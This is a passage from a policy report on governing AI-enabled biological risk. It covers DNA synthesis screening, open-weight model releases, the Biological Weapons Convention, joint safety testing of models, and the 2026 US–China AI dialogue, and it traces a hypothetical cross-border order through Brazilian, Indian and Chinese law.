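A government with no AI industry may feel that the problem is someone else's responsibility. The laboratory trial used only models from three American companies. Those companies earn the profits, employ the specialists and can test a model before anyone else sees it. If a small country demanded its own tests, a developer might stop offering the product there. NTI accepts part of this argument when it advises poorer countries to press for risk assessments in the Global North.

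This division of labour is reasonable for general-purpose models, but less so for biological design tools, which small university teams in many countries can build. China, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also develop or fund their own general-purpose models, so they cannot rely on California alone.

Only the local government, not a foreign developer, can inspect a laboratory in Manila or decide where a university in Lagos buys its DNA.

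### What pushes governments to act

Disasters have prompted several of the laws in the table. SARS helped produce both Singapore's act and China's first rules on pathogen laboratories. The virus had escaped from laboratories in both countries, so their governments knew from experience that this could happen.

Governments tend to guard against the kind of disaster they have just had. Japan legislated against sarin within weeks of the Tokyo subway attack but took eleven more years to require permits for pathogens. COVID-19 killed millions, but none of these countries introduced a clear duty to screen DNA orders in response. No known disaster has yet begun with a chatbot or synthetic DNA, so if governments act on experience, they may wait for one before adopting these controls.

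National security doctrine can make a government act sooner, because security officials plan for attacks that haven't happened. This thinking influenced both Israel's law on disease agents and China's Biosecurity Law.

Doctrine does not determine which threats get priority, and Chinese institutions still rank deliberate misuse below outbreaks and accidents. Security officials may also want their country to have the most capable AI, which would make them less reliable supporters of limits on it.

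Export markets are the most promising influence on DNA screening because they give suppliers a reason to pay for it. Under the new American funding conditions, a company in Shenzhen or Hyderabad that wants to sell to federally funded scientists will need to screen orders even if its own government doesn't require it. Chinese suppliers already check foreign orders more strictly than domestic ones.

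The incentive is limited, because a company can satisfy its American customers and still fill local orders with little checking. A country with no DNA exporters, such as Zambia, has no such incentive. The American policy dates only from November 2026, so nobody yet knows how many foreign suppliers will seek certification.

### Stated reasons and inferred motives

Governments have publicly given only some of these reasons, and outsiders have supplied most of the rest. India, Japan, Canada and Australia have said that they want growth or that existing law is enough, and India has added that its regulators are stretched. Van der Kley quotes no government saying that it neglects biology because biological weapons are ineffective. Chinese officials haven't said that they avoid biological testing to protect the country's open-weight models, so that motive is a plausible inference. The low rankings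 for deliberate misuse in Southeast Asia come mostly from experts RSIS interviewed, so they aren't official policy.

A government's motive affects whether new evidence would change its mind. If India's committee meant what it said about evidence, a trial that found large uplift should lead it to recommend stronger rules. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine such a trial, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak rose to 0.7%, more than double the earlier figure. If the real motive is the technology race, the same trial result might change little, and could even make a powerful biological model more attractive.

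## Can national rules work when models and DNA orders cross borders?

A national rule binds only the people and companies a government can reach. Anyone can copy an open-weight model across a border in minutes, so one country's limits on release do little if developers in another country publish something similar. Synthetic DNA is easier to control because a company has to make it and ship it, but that company is often in a different country from the customer.

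### One order, three countries

Suppose a man in Brazil downloads an open-weight model published by a Chinese company. He runs it on his own computer, uses it to plan biological work and orders DNA from a supplier in India. He has no laboratory licence and means harm, but nobody else knows this yet.

China could have acted only before the release. Officials could have asked the company to hold the model back or tried to use the export control law, but no Chinese rule clearly stops a release on biological grounds. India and Brazil had no say in the release. They could still order companies on their own territory to stop hosting the model, but that would not affect anyone who already has a copy.

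While he uses the model, only Brazil has legal authority over him. Brazil's AI bill is not in force, and its Biosafety Law does not cover design work on a computer, so the police would probably need a tip-off to find out what he was doing. If he had rented computing power from a cloud company abroad, that company's government could have required the company to check its customers.

Indian law applies to the order because the supplier is in India. Under the 2005 weapons act, the supplier commits an offence only if it knows the DNA is intended for a weapon. It may need an export licence if the sequence comes from a pathogen on India's control list. This licensing requirement is the only existing law in the example that might make someone check the sequence before the DNA leaves the country.

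Brazilian customs officers could open the parcel, but they could not tell from the label on the tube what the DNA encodes. Brazil's law is much stronger once the buyer starts work, because individuals may not do genetic engineering independently, but by then he already has the material. If the police later wanted to know what he had bought, they would have to ask India for legal assistance, and they would find out only if the supplier had kept records.

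The result depends heavily on which of the three countries requires screening:

| Only this country requires screening | Effect on the order | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| India | The supplier must check the sequence and the customer first | Suppliers in other countries need not check |
| Brazil | Licensed laboratories must buy from suppliers that screen | He has no licence, and Brazil cannot inspect a company in India |
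| China | None, because no Chinese supplier is involved | The whole order |

India's rule would help the most, but only if it covered exports as well as domestic sales. Even then, the supplier would have to judge whether an unknown customer in Brazil was a genuine scientist. With a searchable register of the institutions that Brazil's biosafety commission certifies, the supplier could immediately see that this customer does not belong to one.

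It is hard to say how much one country's rule would achieve if customers could order elsewhere. ChinaTalk estimates that companies that already screen voluntarily hold roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity. A mandate would therefore disrupt little legitimate trade, but it would still have to reach the hundreds of providers where Zakaria and colleagues found no identifiable screening.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention requires

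Brazil, India and China belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, so each already has a duty to prevent what the man in the example is planning. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article III bars members from transferring such agents to anyone or helping anyone make them. Article IV requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory.

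Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention lets each government decide which measures are necessary. Most have passed a criminal law, and some have added licences for laboratories and exports. A government could reasonably conclude that it also needs synthesis screening, but declining to require it would not clearly break the treaty. Israel has not joined the treaty but has a similar duty under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which in 2004 required every state to have laws and controls that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups.

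Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some developing countries have long argued that the Australia Group's export controls violate it, and they could make the same complaint about a screening system that delayed their scientists' DNA orders more than those from other countries.

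The treaty has no inspectors partly because its drafters thought biological weapons were of little military use. President Nixon said he renounced them in 1969 because their consequences were "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable" (quoted in Patrick and Barton, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Governments that saw little value in the weapons could accept a ban without much checking. The Soviet Union also opposed inspections on its territory, and it ran a large secret weapons programme after joining the treaty.

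Inspection is also technically harder than it is for nuclear weapons. The same equipment can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a small sample can become a large stock in days. Members spent several years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch violators and would expose the secrets of its companies and biodefence laboratories.

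A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia was the first to do so, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Patrick and Barton describe the treaty's staff and resources as meagre. They also write that the American government believes Russia and North Korea have secret biological weapons programmes.

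In December 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group was to cover compliance, verification and the review of new science, and members hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 it came close to creating two permanent bodies, one for scientific review and one for international assistance, but could not reach the consensus required by its rules. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. The search for this report did not establish how the working group's talks ended in December 2025, or what members have done in 2026.

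A scientific review body could help governments manage AI-enabled biological risk even without inspectors. It could tell all members when a new kind of design tool had made their lists of agents out of date, which few small health ministries could work out themselves. Each government would still have to turn its advice into rules for its own laboratories and suppliers.

Patrick and Barton have two priorities. The first is to strengthen the treaty with more staff, better monitoring and penalties for violators. The second is to control the spread of biotechnology, partly through stricter DNA screening. ChinaTalk would keep screening out of the treaty, because screening would then be subject to old disputes about verification, sovereignty and who may inspect whom. That seems right for the technical rules, which suppliers need soon and which have to change as software improves. The treaty is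 more useful for giving governments a legal reason to adopt those rules.

### Common practice without a treaty

An international standard can give suppliers in different countries the same instructions. ISO's proposed screening standard would only be guidance, but a university could require it in purchasing contracts, and a health ministry could make it a condition of a laboratory licence.

The standard would also help a government that wanted to control imports, because World Trade Organization rules encourage members to base technical requirements on international standards. An Indian supplier would find it harder to argue that a requirement based on the standard was disguised protectionism.

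Suppliers also need tools to screen orders. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which grew out of an NTI project and opened in Geneva in 2024, offers free screening software called the Common Mechanism. ChinaTalk considers the software a shared starting point for American and Chinese suppliers, and thinks the Initiative is a more acceptable go-between than an American organisation because it is based in Switzerland. The Initiative cannot inspect or punish companies.

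Purchasing conditions such as the new American ones provide some of the missing pressure. An import condition would go further because it could also cover private buyers. A country too small to assess suppliers could accept certificates from a larger one. Zambia, for instance, could admit synthetic DNA only from companies that American or European assessors had approved. But foreign officials would then decide which sequences and customers looked suspicious, a feature of American screening guidance that Wang Leifan and colleagues dislike.

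None of this affects the model in the example. The nearest equivalent for models is joint testing by AI safety institutes. Ten members, including Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, formed an international network of institutes in November 2024. Around the same time, the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, including for biological ability. Joint testing lets a country with few specialists rely on results from tests it helped design. But China was not a founding member, and the institutes cannot stop a release. They may also hesitate to share their hardest biology questions, because a detailed test of dangerous knowledge is itself sensitive.

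### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have the most advanced models and many of the DNA suppliers, so an agreement between them would cover much of what the other routes miss. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold formal talks on AI. Both worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

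Early plans for US-China AI talks did not appear to include biology. Citing unnamed sources, Chen (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the United States planned to discuss cyberattacks and the alleged copying of American models by Chinese companies. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held 12 hours of talks in New York and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a line for reporting AI incidents.

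Accounts differ on whether Bessent then mentioned biological weapons. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, which carries a report from the Turkish agency Anadolu, says the two sides would define protocols for threats that included the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him directly as mentioning uncontrollable agents, "non-state actors, and cyber non-state actors", but not biology. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* mentions biological weapons, though it may also have relied on Anadolu. Biology is therefore best treated as a possible topic under the heading of terrorism, rather than a confirmed one.

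Trump and Xi approved the arrangement at the White House later that week. The American side named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios).

The US-China incident line would need much more work before it could carry a biological warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. The experts quoted in the article mostly give software examples, such as an agent that breaks into foreign websites or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. China has no national requirement to screen DNA orders, so officials in Beijing might never learn of a suspicious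 order to report to Washington.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has a body with both the ability to test models and authority over national security. For biology, China would also need to involve its health and science ministries, because the regulator that supervises chatbots has no clear role in biosecurity.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange could have included tests for biological uplift. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, but the reported results did not include such an exchange. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that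 use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI and drug controls (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. None of these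 accounts mentions biology or DNA. A search found no report of officials holding a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen, so the leaders' meeting may have taken its place.

### Would China follow an American lead?

Bill Gates told Reuters reporter Dastin in August that China might agree to restrict dangerous model releases if the United States did so first. "The whole world would go along with that," he added. Nobody has really tested this claim, because the United States has not restricted such releases. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up pre-release reviews of advanced models, but they are voluntary and deal with cybersecurity. The government had not published the criteria when Chen wrote in September.

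Some evidence supports Gates. Chen reports that Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks. Chen also quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who says the Chinese side worries that the United States regulates its most advanced models too little. A blog linked to Chinese state media argued that any limits should apply equally to both countries' models. A government with these views might well accept a limit that its rival had already accepted. Trump's promise of joint guardrails, which he had previously resisted, also makes a shared rule a little more likely.

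The evidence against Gates's view is stronger on open-weight models. China's foreign ministry dismissed American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. In early September China also signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed G20 agreement that discourages new rules specific to AI. This is the clearest recent case of China following an American lead on AI regulation, and it was a move towards fewer rules.

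The same rule would also affect the two countries differently. The leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers, so they could comply with a ban on dangerous open releases without changing much. Chinese companies, however, have built their international following on open models. Beijing could easily see such a ban as an American attempt to hold them back, especially after Washington tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

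Even some supporters of US-China dialogue, such as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), would exclude open-source policy from it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes modest technical exchanges that include weapons-related misuse. Excluding open-source policy may be the only way to keep the talks going, but it would also leave out the decision Gates most wants China to make.

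DNA screening is a better candidate for cooperation. ChinaTalk, which called for it before the September talks, distinguishes promises that are safe only if the other side also keeps them from steps that each country would want to take anyway. A limit on model releases is closer to the first kind, because a country that holds back alone may lose ground to its rival. Screening is the second kind, because China would be safer if its suppliers checked their orders even if American suppliers did not. Neither government has to trust the other before it starts. Some Chinese scholars may be receptive. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, calls AI-enabled biological misuse a danger that benefits neither country.

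ChinaTalk suggests that the two governments first agree on which orders suppliers should check, which sequences should trigger a review and what a supplier should find out about its customer. Each would then pass its own law and publish totals, such as the number of orders screened or sent to an expert. The share of orders screened is a better measure than the share of suppliers that pass an outside check, but companies don't like to disclose it. The share of suppliers is easier to report, though a large number of tiny companies can distort it.

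The objections are mostly about information. A government that publishes only totals can hide weak enforcement, and neither side would learn about a dangerous customer who had moved from one country's suppliers to the other's. Sharing customers' names would solve the second problem, but China has been reluctant to discuss biosecurity failures with foreigners, and American officials might not want China to know whom they are investigating. ChinaTalk proposes that each country deal with its own suspicious customers at first. This makes an agreement easier to reach but postpones the cross-border cases that are the main reason to have one.

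Some Americans also worry that Chinese biotechnology companies would pull ahead if only American suppliers had to screen orders. ChinaTalk replies that ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years, so a short check would make little difference. This is convincing for drug companies, but less so for small DNA suppliers that compete on speed and low prices.

The United States has now acted first on DNA, though its new conditions still leave out privately funded buyers. It adopted them two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, which is too short a time to read much into the lack of any reported Chinese response there. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require the suppliers themselves to screen orders. If Congress passed it, American negotiators could ask China to match a law that already bound American companies.
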